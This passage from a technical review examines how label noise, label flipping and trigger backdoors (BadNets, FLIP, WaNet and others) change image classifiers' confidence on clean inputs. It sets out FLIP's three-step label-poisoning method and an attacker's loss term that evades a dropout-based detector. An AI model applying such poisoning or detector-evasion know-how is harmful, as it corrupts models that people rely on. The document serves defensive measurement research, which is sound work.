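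The training curves that show this effect exaggerate it because they plot confidence as how far the whole set of probabilities is from uniform. If a network assigns 60% probability to one of 100 classes and spreads the rest evenly, its confidence by this measure is about 45%.

Once the network has learned the shared patterns, it can reduce the loss further mainly by raising the probability of the wrong label on each mislabelled image. This raises confidence on the training data and makes predictions for similar test images less accurate. By the end of training, the network is overconfident on the mislabelled training images, judged by their true classes, and still underconfident on the correctly labelled ones. On test images, the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy is small for both ResNet-18 and a smaller network, ShuffleNetV2. The gap is small because confidence rose towards accuracy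 as accuracy fell, so it does not show that the noise was harmless. If training raised confidence further, the network would become overconfident on test images too.

The sign of the calibration gap therefore depends partly on when training stops. Khan and Misri trained for only 160 updates, which fits underconfidence. In their runs on clean labels, training on 143 rows for 54 passes instead of four raised accuracy by 1.9 points and ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%. The longer training probably made the model more overconfident, since it was already 4.8 points overconfident after four passes.

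A recent measurement on images also suggests that networks trained from scratch do not stay in the early phase. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. The networks' ECEs do not show the sign of the calibration gap, but they put an upper bound on its size, because ECE is always at least the gap's absolute value. The last column below gives the gap, computed with the formula above, that each network would have if it were calibrated to the noisy labels.

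| Network | Noise | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Gap if calibrated to noisy labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 68.2 | 6.4 | −13.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 40% | 61.0 | 16.0 | −24.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20% | 70.2 | 2.9 | −14.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | 40% | 64.4 | 9.6 | −25.6 |

In all four cases the measured ECE is too small for such a gap. The networks were more confident than pure averaging would make them, as expected if they had fitted some of the wrong labels. It is unclear whether they were overconfident. WRN-28-10 had an ECE of 2.9% despite 20% wrong labels, which is lower than many networks reach on clean data.

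The same experiment shows that lower ECE can come with lower accuracy. Horowitz and Gal propose an extra training term that makes a network give similar probabilities to similar images. Under label noise, this term lowered ECE in all four cases but reduced accuracy in three of them. For ResNet-50 at 40% noise, ECE fell from 16.0% to 9.7% and accuracy from 61.0% to 57.0%.

### Deliberate label flipping

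Attackers would normally concentrate wrong labels where they do the most damage, but there is very little evidence on how this affects calibration. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* flipped 5% to 20% of the labels of handwritten digits. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost 7.05 points at the 20% rate. The forest's confidence may still have changed, but the study did not test this. If the forest's probabilities are averages over its trees, wrong labels should reduce the winning class's share well before they change the winner, as in a network that averages.

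Mathematical guarantees against label flipping also concern only the predicted class. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many training labels an attacker can change without changing the prediction for a given input. Their method applies to ensembles in which each network trains on a separate part of the data and has one vote, so a changed label can affect only one vote. Suppose nine of ten networks vote "truck" and the attacker changes three of these votes to "deer". The ensemble still predicts "truck", by six votes to four, so a guarantee that covers this attack holds. But the share of votes for "truck", which a user might read as confidence, has dropped from 90% to 60%.

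An attack on a single rare class could leave the overall calibration gap almost unchanged. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", or 0.5% of the training set, made a classifier label 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks make up only about 3% of the data. The result is surprising because the attack relabelled only about one truck in six, so averaging over the labels would leave the prediction for most trucks unchanged, and memorising them would send only about a sixth of trucks to "car". If the classifier was highly confident in these mistakes, its calibration gap on trucks would be more than 90 points, but the overall gap would rise by less than three points. The published results give only accuracy and attack success, which are not enough to determine whether calibration changed in this way.

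Horowitz and Gal simulated label noise in only half of the classes and found that confidence was too high in some regions of the input space and too low in others, compared with the true frequencies of the noisy labels. Such errors can cancel out in the calibration gap.

The largest calibration error reported for asymmetric label noise, an ECE of 0.35 on CIFAR-10 at high noise levels, comes from a weak source. It appears in a paper written by an AI system and reprinted in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), which describes that system. The AI-written paper also reports that ECE grew faster under asymmetric noise than under symmetric noise. Human annotators found errors in the paper, including an accuracy of 85% that should have been 75%.

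This result seems to contradict Khan and Misri, who measured a lower ECE for confusable-pair noise than for symmetric noise at the same rate. Both could be right if one paper's models were underconfident and the other's were overconfident. Asymmetric noise of this kind tends to reduce accuracy more, which lowers ECE in an underconfident model by bringing accuracy closer to confidence, but raises it in an overconfident one. This explanation is a conjecture, because the ECE in the AI-written paper does not show whether its models were underconfident or overconfident.

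### FLIP: a backdoor from labels alone

Label flipping can also plant a backdoor. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, present an attack called FLIP in which the victim trains on untouched images with some wrong labels. The network never sees the trigger during training, yet it responds to the trigger afterwards. FLIP has three steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" networks on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, in which triggered trucks have the label "deer", and saves their parameters along the way.
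2. The attacker looks for labels that make clean images push a network in the same direction as the backdoored images do. Starting from saved parameters $\theta_k$, one training step on backdoored images leads to $\theta_{k+1}$, and one step on the clean versions with adjusted labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

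3. The adjusted labels are probabilities over the classes. The attacker picks the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class and gives them that class as their label.

The results below are for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with a trigger of small black-and-white patches in the four corners. Jha and colleagues averaged ten runs. They measured the attack success rate only on truck images that contain the trigger.

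| Changed labels | Share of training set | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.52 | – | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.03 | 0.49 | 95.3 |
| 500 | 1% | 91.59 | 0.93 | 99.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.80 | 1.72 | 99.5 |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.91 | 2.61 | 99.9 |

The label-noise results are consistent with two opposite predictions for confidence on clean inputs. With 500 wrong labels, averaging should shift the calibration gap by about −1 point and leave accuracy almost unchanged, whereas memorising should lower accuracy by about a point and shift the gap by +1 point. Memorising fits the table better, because accuracy falls by nearly the share of changed labels in every row. If so, FLIP would make a network more overconfident on clean images.

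The accuracy figures do not prove this, because FLIP does not choose images at random. If the chosen trucks resemble each other, "deer" labels could outnumber "truck" labels among those images and others like them. An averaging network would then also misclassify similar test images, but with moderate confidence.

The wrong labels, not the backdoor, seem to cause the loss of accuracy. When *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels and a patch in only one corner, attack success was 32.4%, but clean accuracy was 89.94%, almost the same as in the original. FLIP's training images contain no trigger that could account for the wrong labels, so a successful attack may disturb clean confidence as much as a failed one, unlike in an ordinary dirty-label attack.

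A shift should be easiest to see on trucks, which had 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels in the re-run. That is 26% of all trucks in the training set. Averaging would lower confidence on clean trucks by roughly 26 points, and memorising would make about a quarter of them wrong with high confidence. Over the whole test set, either effect comes to only about three points. In the re-run, the trained network's loss on a training image was a fair but imperfect guide to whether its label was wrong. To catch 90% of the changed labels this way, a defender would also have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images. The network had therefore fitted many wrong labels about as well as some correct ones, which again suggests partial memorising.

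A variant called softFLIP might affect confidence more directly. It applies to distillation, where a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each image. An ordinary backdoor does not survive distillation. In one test, the student had a clean accuracy of 94.39% and an attack success rate of 0.20%. In softFLIP, the attacker supplies probabilities that mix the true label with the adjusted labels from step 2. Images whose largest probability still belongs to the true class then have a target below 100% for that class. This should reduce the student's confidence on clean images, though that is also a conjecture.

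Nobody appears to have measured confidence on clean inputs after FLIP or softFLIP. Jha and colleagues evaluate their attacks by clean accuracy and attack success, as does the re-run. Training time should not be an obstacle, since one network took about 56 minutes in the re-run. Comparing a FLIP network's calibration gap on the 1,000 clean test trucks with that of a network trained on the original labels would show whether the FLIP network averages its training labels or memorises them.

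## Clean-input confidence measured in backdoored classifiers

There appears to be no published direct measurement of how a trigger backdoor changes calibration on clean inputs, for any attack type or poisoning rate, though a paper's appendix could contain one. Such a measurement would compare the ECE, Brier score, negative log-likelihood or reliability diagram of a backdoored classifier with that of a matching clean one.

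One reason is that the field settled early on accuracy as the test of normal behaviour. *BadNets* (2017) introduced the best-known backdoor attack, which puts a small patch in the corner of some training images and relabels them. In 90 single-pixel attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and sometimes 0.05 points below it. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) still measures the ordinary usefulness of a backdoored language model by its clean accuracy.

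Expected calibration error (ECE) is more common in work on attacks against models already in use. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested four model configurations, all with an ECE below 4% on clean inputs. When an attacker planted misleading content in the inputs, ECE rose to between 6.9% and 52.8%. But the attacker did not alter the training data, so the clean-input figures describe models that were not poisoned.

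The evidence on backdoor training is therefore indirect. It comes from comparing the probabilities of clean and backdoored networks, measuring confidence on some training images, and damaging a network to see how its predictions change.

### Comparing probabilities image by image

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, come closest to a direct measurement. They planted the BadNets backdoor in ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each network's probabilities on clean images with those of a clean network. One of their five measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the images. If the clean network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the backdoored one gives it $p^*_k$, the divergence for one image is

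$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p^*_k}$$

It is zero if the two networks agree exactly. With two classes, it is about 0.2 if one network gives the first class a probability of 95% and the other gives it 70%.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | KL divergence from clean network | Correlation of errors with clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.72 | – | – | – |
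| Backdoored, trained from scratch | 94.74 | 99.57 | 0.193 | 0.547 |
| Backdoored, starting from the clean network, all data | 94.79 | 99.35 | 0.051 | 0.739 |
| Backdoored, starting from the clean network, 640 images | 93.58 | 97.63 | 0.071 | 0.697 |

The network trained from scratch is almost exactly as accurate as the clean one, but it makes different mistakes. If the correlation in the last column compares right and wrong answers image by image, both networks misclassify the same 3.0% or so of the images, and each misclassifies another 2.3% that the other gets right.

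The backdoor may not have caused the difference, because two clean networks also end up with different probabilities if they start from different random weights. The comparison has no second clean network to measure this effect. The networks that started from the clean one diverged less, which suggests that much of the 0.193 comes from starting with different random weights.

The divergence also has no sign, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It doesn't determine the size of a shift either. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.193 allows mean confidence to differ by up to 31 percentage points in either direction.

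### Stable confidence on target-class training images

In *Confidence Matters*, Wang and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, using a 4×4 square in the lower right corner as the trigger. As they raised the poisoning rate, confidence on clean images stayed roughly stable, while confidence on poisoned images rose above it. When the attack success rate reached 85%, average confidence was 0.92 on clean images and 0.95 on poisoned ones. Poisoned images also received higher confidence than clean ones in four other attacks.

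The comparison uses only clean training images from the target class, which limits what it can show about calibration. A network has already fitted its training images, so its confidence on them is a poor guide to its confidence on new ones. The missed-fraction formula also predicts no loss of confidence on clean target-class images, even if the network misses every trigger and becomes less confident about all the other classes. A flat curve for the target class is therefore as consistent with that case as with a harmless backdoor.

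Wang and colleagues also list clean accuracy and attack success by poisoning rate. The last column below gives the result of the missed-fraction formula for their figures, with the share of failed attacks as the missed fraction.

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Predicted change in calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.85 | – | – |
| 0.1% | 85.39 | 77.71 | −0.02 |
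| 3% | 85.05 | 96.34 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 84.95 | 96.85 | −0.3 |
| 30% | 83.44 | 97.33 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 80.33 | 98.23 | −1.6 |

At high poisoning rates, accuracy falls by more than missed triggers can explain, even if the network memorises the wrong labels on the images whose triggers it missed. This is probably because the network has fewer clean images to learn from, half as many at a 50% rate. The lower accuracy could push the calibration gap the other way, toward overconfidence. If confidence stayed as steady on test images as it did on training images, the 5.5-point fall in accuracy would make the network 5.5 points more overconfident. This is an inference, since nobody measured confidence on the test images.

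*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) offers a little evidence that confidence on clean inputs stays stable. For each of eight attack set-ups, it trained 100,000 small ResNet-9 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed between 86.2% and 87.1% at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. The average margin of five clean images, which measures how far the correct class is ahead of the others, stayed constant as the number of poisoned samples grew. A larger margin generally means higher confidence, so this is consistent with no shift in confidence. With so many networks, random variation in training has little effect on the results, but five images are too few to represent a test set, and their average could hide changes in opposite directions.

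### Clean images under dropout

Dropout switches off random units in a network, normally only during training, to prevent overfitting. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained ResNet-18 networks without dropout on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. They then switched dropout on at test time and counted how often the predicted class changed over three passes.

At a dropout rate of 0.7, about 80% of predictions on clean images changed in networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor (WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the whole image). Almost all of the changed predictions were for the target class. Predictions on poisoned images mostly stayed the same.

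The 80% figure is partly a product of the method, because Li and colleagues choose the dropout rate so that the share of changed predictions on clean images is close to 0.8 and differs as much as possible from the share in the full training set. Clean networks also change their predictions under dropout. In the clean network, about 60% of the clean training images that changed class went to class 3 (cat). The backdoor's distinctive effect is to make the target class the one that predictions shift to.

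The strength of the effect varied by attack and dataset. A VGG16 network behaved much like the ResNet-18. Other attacks on CIFAR-10 also shifted predictions on clean images toward the target class, but the shift was weak for ISSBA, which adds different invisible noise to each image. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, most of the clean images whose predicted class changed moved to a few other classes, and only some moved to the target class.

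Li and colleagues attribute the effect to "neuron bias". In their account, a backdoored network with all its units active has enough features to recognise a truck, but dropout removes many of them, and the network then predicts the class that training favoured most. Their feature maps support this. A clean image and its triggered copy produced clearly different maps without dropout and almost identical ones with it. The larger target-class weights that Fields and colleagues found could explain why the network defaults to that class, but nobody seems to have tested the link.

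An attacker can also train against this test. Li and colleagues added a loss term that rewards a network for keeping its confidence under dropout. For BadNets, clean accuracy stayed at 83–84%, but the backdoored network behaved differently under dropout, so the test needed a dropout rate of 0.8 to detect the poisoned images.

### Clean images after scaling the weights

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, changed the weights instead of the units. They scaled the learned numbers that batch-normalisation layers use to rescale and shift the signals between other layers. A ResNet-18 has twenty batch-normalisation layers. They multiplied the learned numbers by 1.5 in the last of these layers, then in the last two, and so on. For 2,000 test images, they tracked the probability of the class that the unscaled network had predicted. Once the predicted class changes, this probability is no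 longer confidence in the usual sense, because the scaled network can be very sure of a different class.

When a clean network was scaled, its confidence fell at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. In networks trained on 10% poisoned data, confidence fell for clean images but stayed nearly unchanged for triggered ones. Since clean images lose confidence under scaling in both clean and backdoored networks, the fall alone can't be used to identify a backdoor's effect on them. Hou and colleagues analyse how confidence falls but don't examine whether its starting level differs between the two kinds of network.

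Hou and colleagues also plotted the confidence of clean images from the target class and from other classes, before and after scaling, for four attacks on CIFAR-10. Scaling reduced confidence in both groups to below 0.9, while most poisoned images stayed above that level. Unexpectedly to them, the clean target-class images tended to drift towards classes that are hard to learn, such as "cat".

Their false-alarm rates measure this more precisely. To detect triggered images, they average the probability of the original class over five scaled networks and flag any image whose average exceeds 0.9. A clean image causes a false alarm if its average stays above that threshold. The number of scaled layers depends on when the network starts to misclassify more than 60% of a small clean sample, so the scaling damages each network by a roughly comparable amount. The last column weights the target class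 at one tenth, its share of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Attack | Trigger | Target class (%) | Other classes (%) | All classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | corner patch | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| PhysicalBA | patch, with spatial changes to the image | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| ISSBA | invisible noise, different for each image | 17.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Ada-Patch | patches designed to evade defences | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
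| Blend | a second image, faintly blended in | 18.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| BATT | rotation by 16 degrees | 0.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 69.2 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

Five clean networks with different random seeds had rates between 2.1% and 3.0%. The rates for BATT and WaNet are well outside this range, so their backdoors probably changed how clean images respond to scaling. WaNet's clean accuracy was 94.8%, against 94.4% for a clean network, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the difference.

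Under WaNet, Blend and ISSBA, clean images from the target class keep their confidence far more often than other clean images. Hou and colleagues don't break down the clean networks' rates by class, so part of this difference could come from the class itself. But the target class is the same for all seven attacks and its rate ranges from 0.2% to 69.2%, so the attack must have a large effect on it.

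### Whether the results agree

A backdoored network can be as confident as a clean one on undisturbed images even if it responds very differently to disturbances. Suppose that in a clean network, the features of a truck image add 9 to the "truck" logit and all other logits are zero, so confidence is 99.9%. Suppose also that a backdoored network has a built-in advantage of 5 for "deer", but that after training, truck features cancel it by subtracting 5 from the "deer" logit. Both networks then have the same logits on the truck image, and so the same confidence.

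Now suppose a disturbance removes 70% of the contribution from the features. The clean network has a "truck" logit of 2.7 and still predicts "truck", with 62% confidence. The backdoored network also has a "truck" logit of 2.7, but its "deer" logit is now 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so it predicts "deer" with 59% confidence.

This could reconcile the flat curve in *Confidence Matters* with the dropout results. It doesn't prove that undisturbed confidence is stable, because the flat curve covers only target-class training images.

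Dropout sent most clean images to the target class, whereas scaling sent target-class images to "cat". Hou and colleagues prove that strong enough scaling of a single layer sends every input to the target class, assuming that the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. In their tests, the result depended on the layer. Scaling the fifth layer by a factor of 100 sent more than 91% of clean images to the target class under all four attacks they tried. Scaling the fifteenth layer by the same factor sent 27% there for BadNets and at least 96% for the other three attacks. Clean images therefore often, but not always, fall back to the target class, depending on the attack, the dataset and the kind of damage.

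Zhang and colleagues repeated an earlier test that counts how often a network gives more than 95% confidence to images with Gaussian noise. The test easily detected the BadNets network trained from scratch, because backdoored networks tend to be more confident on such images than clean ones, but networks whose training started from the clean network were not detected. A backdoored classifier could be well calibrated on a clean test set and still be overconfident on blurred or grainy photographs, perhaps mostly when it predicts the target class. This is a conjecture, because noise images are not ordinary inputs and the test does not measure calibration.

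### What a sound measurement would take

The basic experiment compares the calibration gaps of a clean network and an otherwise identical poisoned one before any temperature scaling. Comparing a single pair of networks can reveal only a large shift.

Part of the difficulty is the size of the test set. With 10,000 images and 95% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

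or about 0.2 points. The error of the calibration gap is of similar size, since most of it comes from chance in which answers are right.

Random seeds also add variation, and Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much. Six of their networks had poisoning rates between 0.05% and 0.10%, or 25 to 50 of 50,000 images. Their clean accuracies ranged from 85.13% to 85.65%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Accuracy mostly rose as the poisoning rate fell, so the poison may have caused part of this spread. But the networks with the highest and lowest accuracies differ by at most 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of the training set, so chance probably accounts for much of it.

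If the calibration gap varies about as much between seeds, the two sources combine to $\sqrt{0.22^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.3$ points per network. The difference between one clean and one poisoned network then has a standard error of $0.3 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$ points, so a half-point shift is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. With $m$ networks of each kind, the standard error falls to

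$$\text{SE} = 0.3 \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because networks tested on the same images share part of their sampling error.

By a common standard, an experiment should detect a real shift four times out of five at the 5% significance level. The shift must then be about 2.8 standard errors, so detecting a shift of $d$ points requires $m = 2\,(2.8 \times 0.3 / d)^2$.

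| Shift in gap (points) | Case in which the missed-fraction formula predicts it | Networks of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10% poison, 20% of triggers missed | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1% poison, all triggers missed | 2 |
| 0.5 | – | 6 |
| 0.3 | 10% poison, 97% attack success | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10% poison, 99% attack success | about 140 |

Even for the largest shift, a study needs two or three networks of each kind to check the assumed 0.3 points. The last row shows that an ordinary study can't detect the small shift predicted for a very successful backdoor, though one on the scale of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* could. An experiment with five networks of each kind that finds no difference can rule out a shift of a point or more, but it can't show that the backdoor has no effect on confidence.

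Backdoored and clean networks should also have equal clean accuracy when their calibration is compared, because the gap is confidence minus accuracy. If a network loses three points of accuracy while its mean confidence stays the same, it becomes three points more overconfident. Such losses are common. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ISSBA reduced clean accuracy from 85.3% to 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.5% to 45.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy separately would show which of them changed.

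Two extra sets of networks would help identify the cause. One set, trained on the clean data without the images the attacker altered, would show the effect of having less clean data. The other, trained on the altered images with their wrong labels but without the trigger, would show the effect of pure label noise. If the poisoned networks resemble the first set, they have learned to treat the triggered images separately. If their confidence moves towards that of the second set, missed triggers are the likely cause.

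The results should be broken down by class, since the predicted errors for the target class and the other classes have opposite signs and can cancel. Grouping images by predicted class is more useful than grouping them by true class, because a user sees only the prediction. Breaking the results down also increases the sampling error. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so at 95% accuracy the standard error for one network is 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for the full test set. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100, and at 75% accuracy the standard error is 4.3 points.

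Studies should report ECE alongside the gap, using the same bins and test images for every network, because ECE includes errors that cancel across confidence levels and so don't show up in the gap. They should compute both metrics for each network and then average the results. Averaging the networks' probabilities first would measure an ensemble, which is usually less confident than its members.

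## Label smoothing and backdoor training

Label smoothing, a common training technique, uses targets that give a little probability to every class instead of all of it to one. This directly changes a network's confidence and can make it underconfident on clean inputs even if nobody has tampered with its training data. A clean network and a backdoored one are therefore comparable only if their developers otherwise trained them the same way.

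### The confidence that smoothing aims for

With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\delta$, the target probability of class $k$ for an image with label $y$ is

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

With label smoothing at $\delta = 0.1$ and ten classes, the labelled class gets a target probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. Without smoothing, the labelled class gets 1 and the others get 0, which is called a "hard" label.

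*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) derives how label smoothing changes training. The slope of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target. With a hard label, the predicted probability is always below the target of 1, so training keeps raising the labelled class's logit. With smoothing, training raises that logit until the probability reaches its target of 0.91 and lowers it above that. When every class is at its target, the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, or about 4.5.

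If a network's accuracy is above 91% and its confidence stays near the target, it must be underconfident. At 97% accuracy and 91% confidence, the calibration gap is −6 points. Lower accuracy doesn't rule out underconfidence either. A learner that estimated probabilities perfectly would reproduce the smoothed ones, and its gap at accuracy $A$ would be

$$\text{gap} = -\delta\left(A - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

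With the same settings, confidence minus accuracy is −8.5 points at 95% accuracy and −7 points at 80%. Real networks are often overconfident without smoothing, so smoothing may correct this fully, partly or too much.

Label smoothing of 0.1 with ten classes has the same effect as symmetric noise in 9% of the labels for a network that averages its labels. Unlike the noise, smoothing gives no image a wrong label for the network to memorise.

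The founding study of smoothing and calibration, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), tested networks that were substantially overconfident without smoothing. For a ResNet-56 with about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100, smoothing of 0.05 reduced ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%. For another network trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing of 0.1 reduced ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%.

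Later results show that label smoothing can overshoot and leave a network underconfident. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, applied smoothing of 0.05 and fitted the temperature that best corrected each network's confidence. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so it indicates an overconfident network, and one below 1 indicates an underconfident network.

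| Dataset | ECE, hard labels (%) | ECE, smoothed (%) | Best temperature, hard labels | Best temperature, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 3.78 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 6.73 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| STL-10 (ten classes) | 10.51 | 12.51 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Label smoothing made the networks underconfident on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but it improved ECE on CIFAR-10. An ECE for a smoothed network therefore needs to be reported with whether the network is overconfident or underconfident, just as it does for a poisoned network.

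When a model is underconfident for no known reason, the cause may be label smoothing rather than a backdoor. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found strong underconfidence in only one of the image-model families it compared, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. This was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which the study suggests is the reason.

### Face recognition networks

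Struppek and colleagues studied a privacy attack that reconstructs people's faces from a face recognition network. They found that label smoothing makes the attack easier, while smoothing with a negative factor makes it harder but lowers accuracy somewhat. With a factor of −0.05, the target for the correct class is above 1, which no probability can reach, so training keeps raising confidence indefinitely.

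Their appendix also lists calibration errors. CelebA and FaceScrub are collections of celebrity photographs, from which they used 1,000 and 530 people.

| Data and network | Smoothing factor | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 0.1 | 95.27 | 0.400 |
| | 0 | 87.85 | 0.117 |
| | −0.05 | 84.79 | 0.200 |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 0.3 | 96.96 | 0.325 |
| | 0.2 | 97.23 | 0.248 |
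| | 0.1 | 97.39 | 0.194 |
| | 0 | 94.93 | 0.062 |
| | −0.05 | 91.45 | 0.147 |

Struppek and colleagues call the last column ECE, but they square the difference between confidence and accuracy in each of ten bins instead of taking its absolute value, which gives large differences more weight. The values can be compared with each other but not with ECEs from other papers, because this version is never smaller than the usual ECE with the same bins.

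On CelebA, label smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy by more than seven points and more than tripled the calibration error, to 0.400. Most of that error was underconfidence. The smoothed network got 4.7% of the photographs wrong, and total overconfidence can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so overconfidence explains at most 0.047 of the mean squared calibration error of 0.160. Underconfidence must explain the rest, and mean confidence must have been at least 6.6 points below accuracy. If all bins were off by a similar amount, it was about 40 points below.

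The smoothed target for 1,000 classes is 0.90, only about five points below the accuracy, so the network's confidence on new photographs must have been much lower than its target. A likely reason is that smoothing limits the correct logit's lead over the others, to about 9.1 for 1,000 classes. If the lead is a quarter smaller on a new photograph than on the training photographs, confidence falls from 90% to 48%, although the correct person is still far ahead of everyone else. A network trained on hard labels might have a lead of 20, and losing a quarter of that would leave its confidence at 99.97%.

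This explanation is an inference, but it fits the results Struppek and colleagues got when they trained on fewer photographs, which should make new photographs less like the training set. On FaceScrub with label smoothing of 0.1, the calibration error rose from 0.321 with 50 photographs per person to 0.537 with ten. With hard labels, it rose from 0.068 to 0.211.

Five of the six pairs of networks had larger calibration errors with label smoothing than with hard labels. The exception was DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, where the error was 0.187 with hard labels and 0.045 with smoothing.

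### A backdoor test with smoothing

Struppek and colleagues also tested whether smoothing affects backdoors. They used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because FaceScrub and CelebA had too few photographs per person for stable training on poisoned data. They trained ResNet-152 networks with 10% of the images poisoned and relabelled as the target class. The BadNets trigger was a small checkerboard in one corner, and the Blended trigger was a faint noise pattern over the whole image.

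| Smoothing factor | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Clean | 81.71 | – |
| | BadNets | 80.59 | 98.64 |
| | Blended | 80.41 | 98.25 |
| 0 | Clean | 82.37 | – |
| | BadNets | 81.17 | 100.0 |
| | Blended | 80.31 | 95.48 |
| −0.05 | Clean | 78.17 | – |
| | BadNets | 14.62 | 100.0 |
| | Blended | 72.76 | 48.05 |

Ordinary smoothing did not stop either attack. Attack success was slightly lower with smoothing for BadNets and slightly higher for Blended, and clean accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points in each comparison. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

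The paper reports calibration for the face networks but not for this test. The missed-fraction formula, with failed attacks counted as missed triggers, gives a rough estimate that poisoning should have lowered mean confidence by less than half a point in all four networks trained with a smoothing factor of 0.1 or 0. Smoothing should have lowered it by about seven points, according to the formula for an ideal learner at 80% accuracy. If so, the difference in confidence between a smoothed backdoored network and an unsmoothed clean one would have come almost entirely from smoothing.

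The smoothed networks could still have been either overconfident or underconfident. A network trained on hard labels may be more than seven points overconfident at 80% accuracy.

With negative smoothing, the BadNets network had 14.62% clean accuracy, not far above the 10% it would get by always predicting the same class. It probably assigned nearly every image to the target class, in which case its 100% attack success is not evidence that it learned the trigger. The Blended network missed about half the triggers, and its clean accuracy was 5.4 points lower than that of the clean network. If it had memorised the wrong labels on those images, its accuracy would be expected to fall by about four points. Since negative smoothing raises confidence, such a network would probably be overconfident on its additional mistakes.

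### Smoothing and missed triggers together

Suppose a developer applies smoothing to a training set without knowing that it contains dirty-label poison. For a network that averages its labels, let $q$ be the probability of the target class that results from missed triggers alone. A clean image from another class then gets

$$p_{\text{true}} = (1-\delta)(1-q) + \frac{\delta}{K} \qquad\quad p_{\text{target}} = (1-\delta)\,q + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

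Each remaining class gets $\delta/K$. Clean images of the target class keep the ordinary smoothed confidence of $1 - \delta + \delta/K$. The table gives the results for ten balanced classes, smoothing of 0.1 and a 10% poisoning rate, assuming all predictions are correct. The example image is a truck and the target class is "deer".

| Training | Truck (%) | Deer (%) | Each other class (%) | Calibration gap (points) |
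|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, smoothed | 91.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −9.0 |
| Poisoned, all triggers missed, hard labels | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −9.0 |
| Poisoned, all triggers missed, smoothed | 82.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | −17.1 |
| Poisoned, 20% missed, hard labels | 97.8 | 2.2 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Poisoned, 20% missed, smoothed | 89.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −10.8 |

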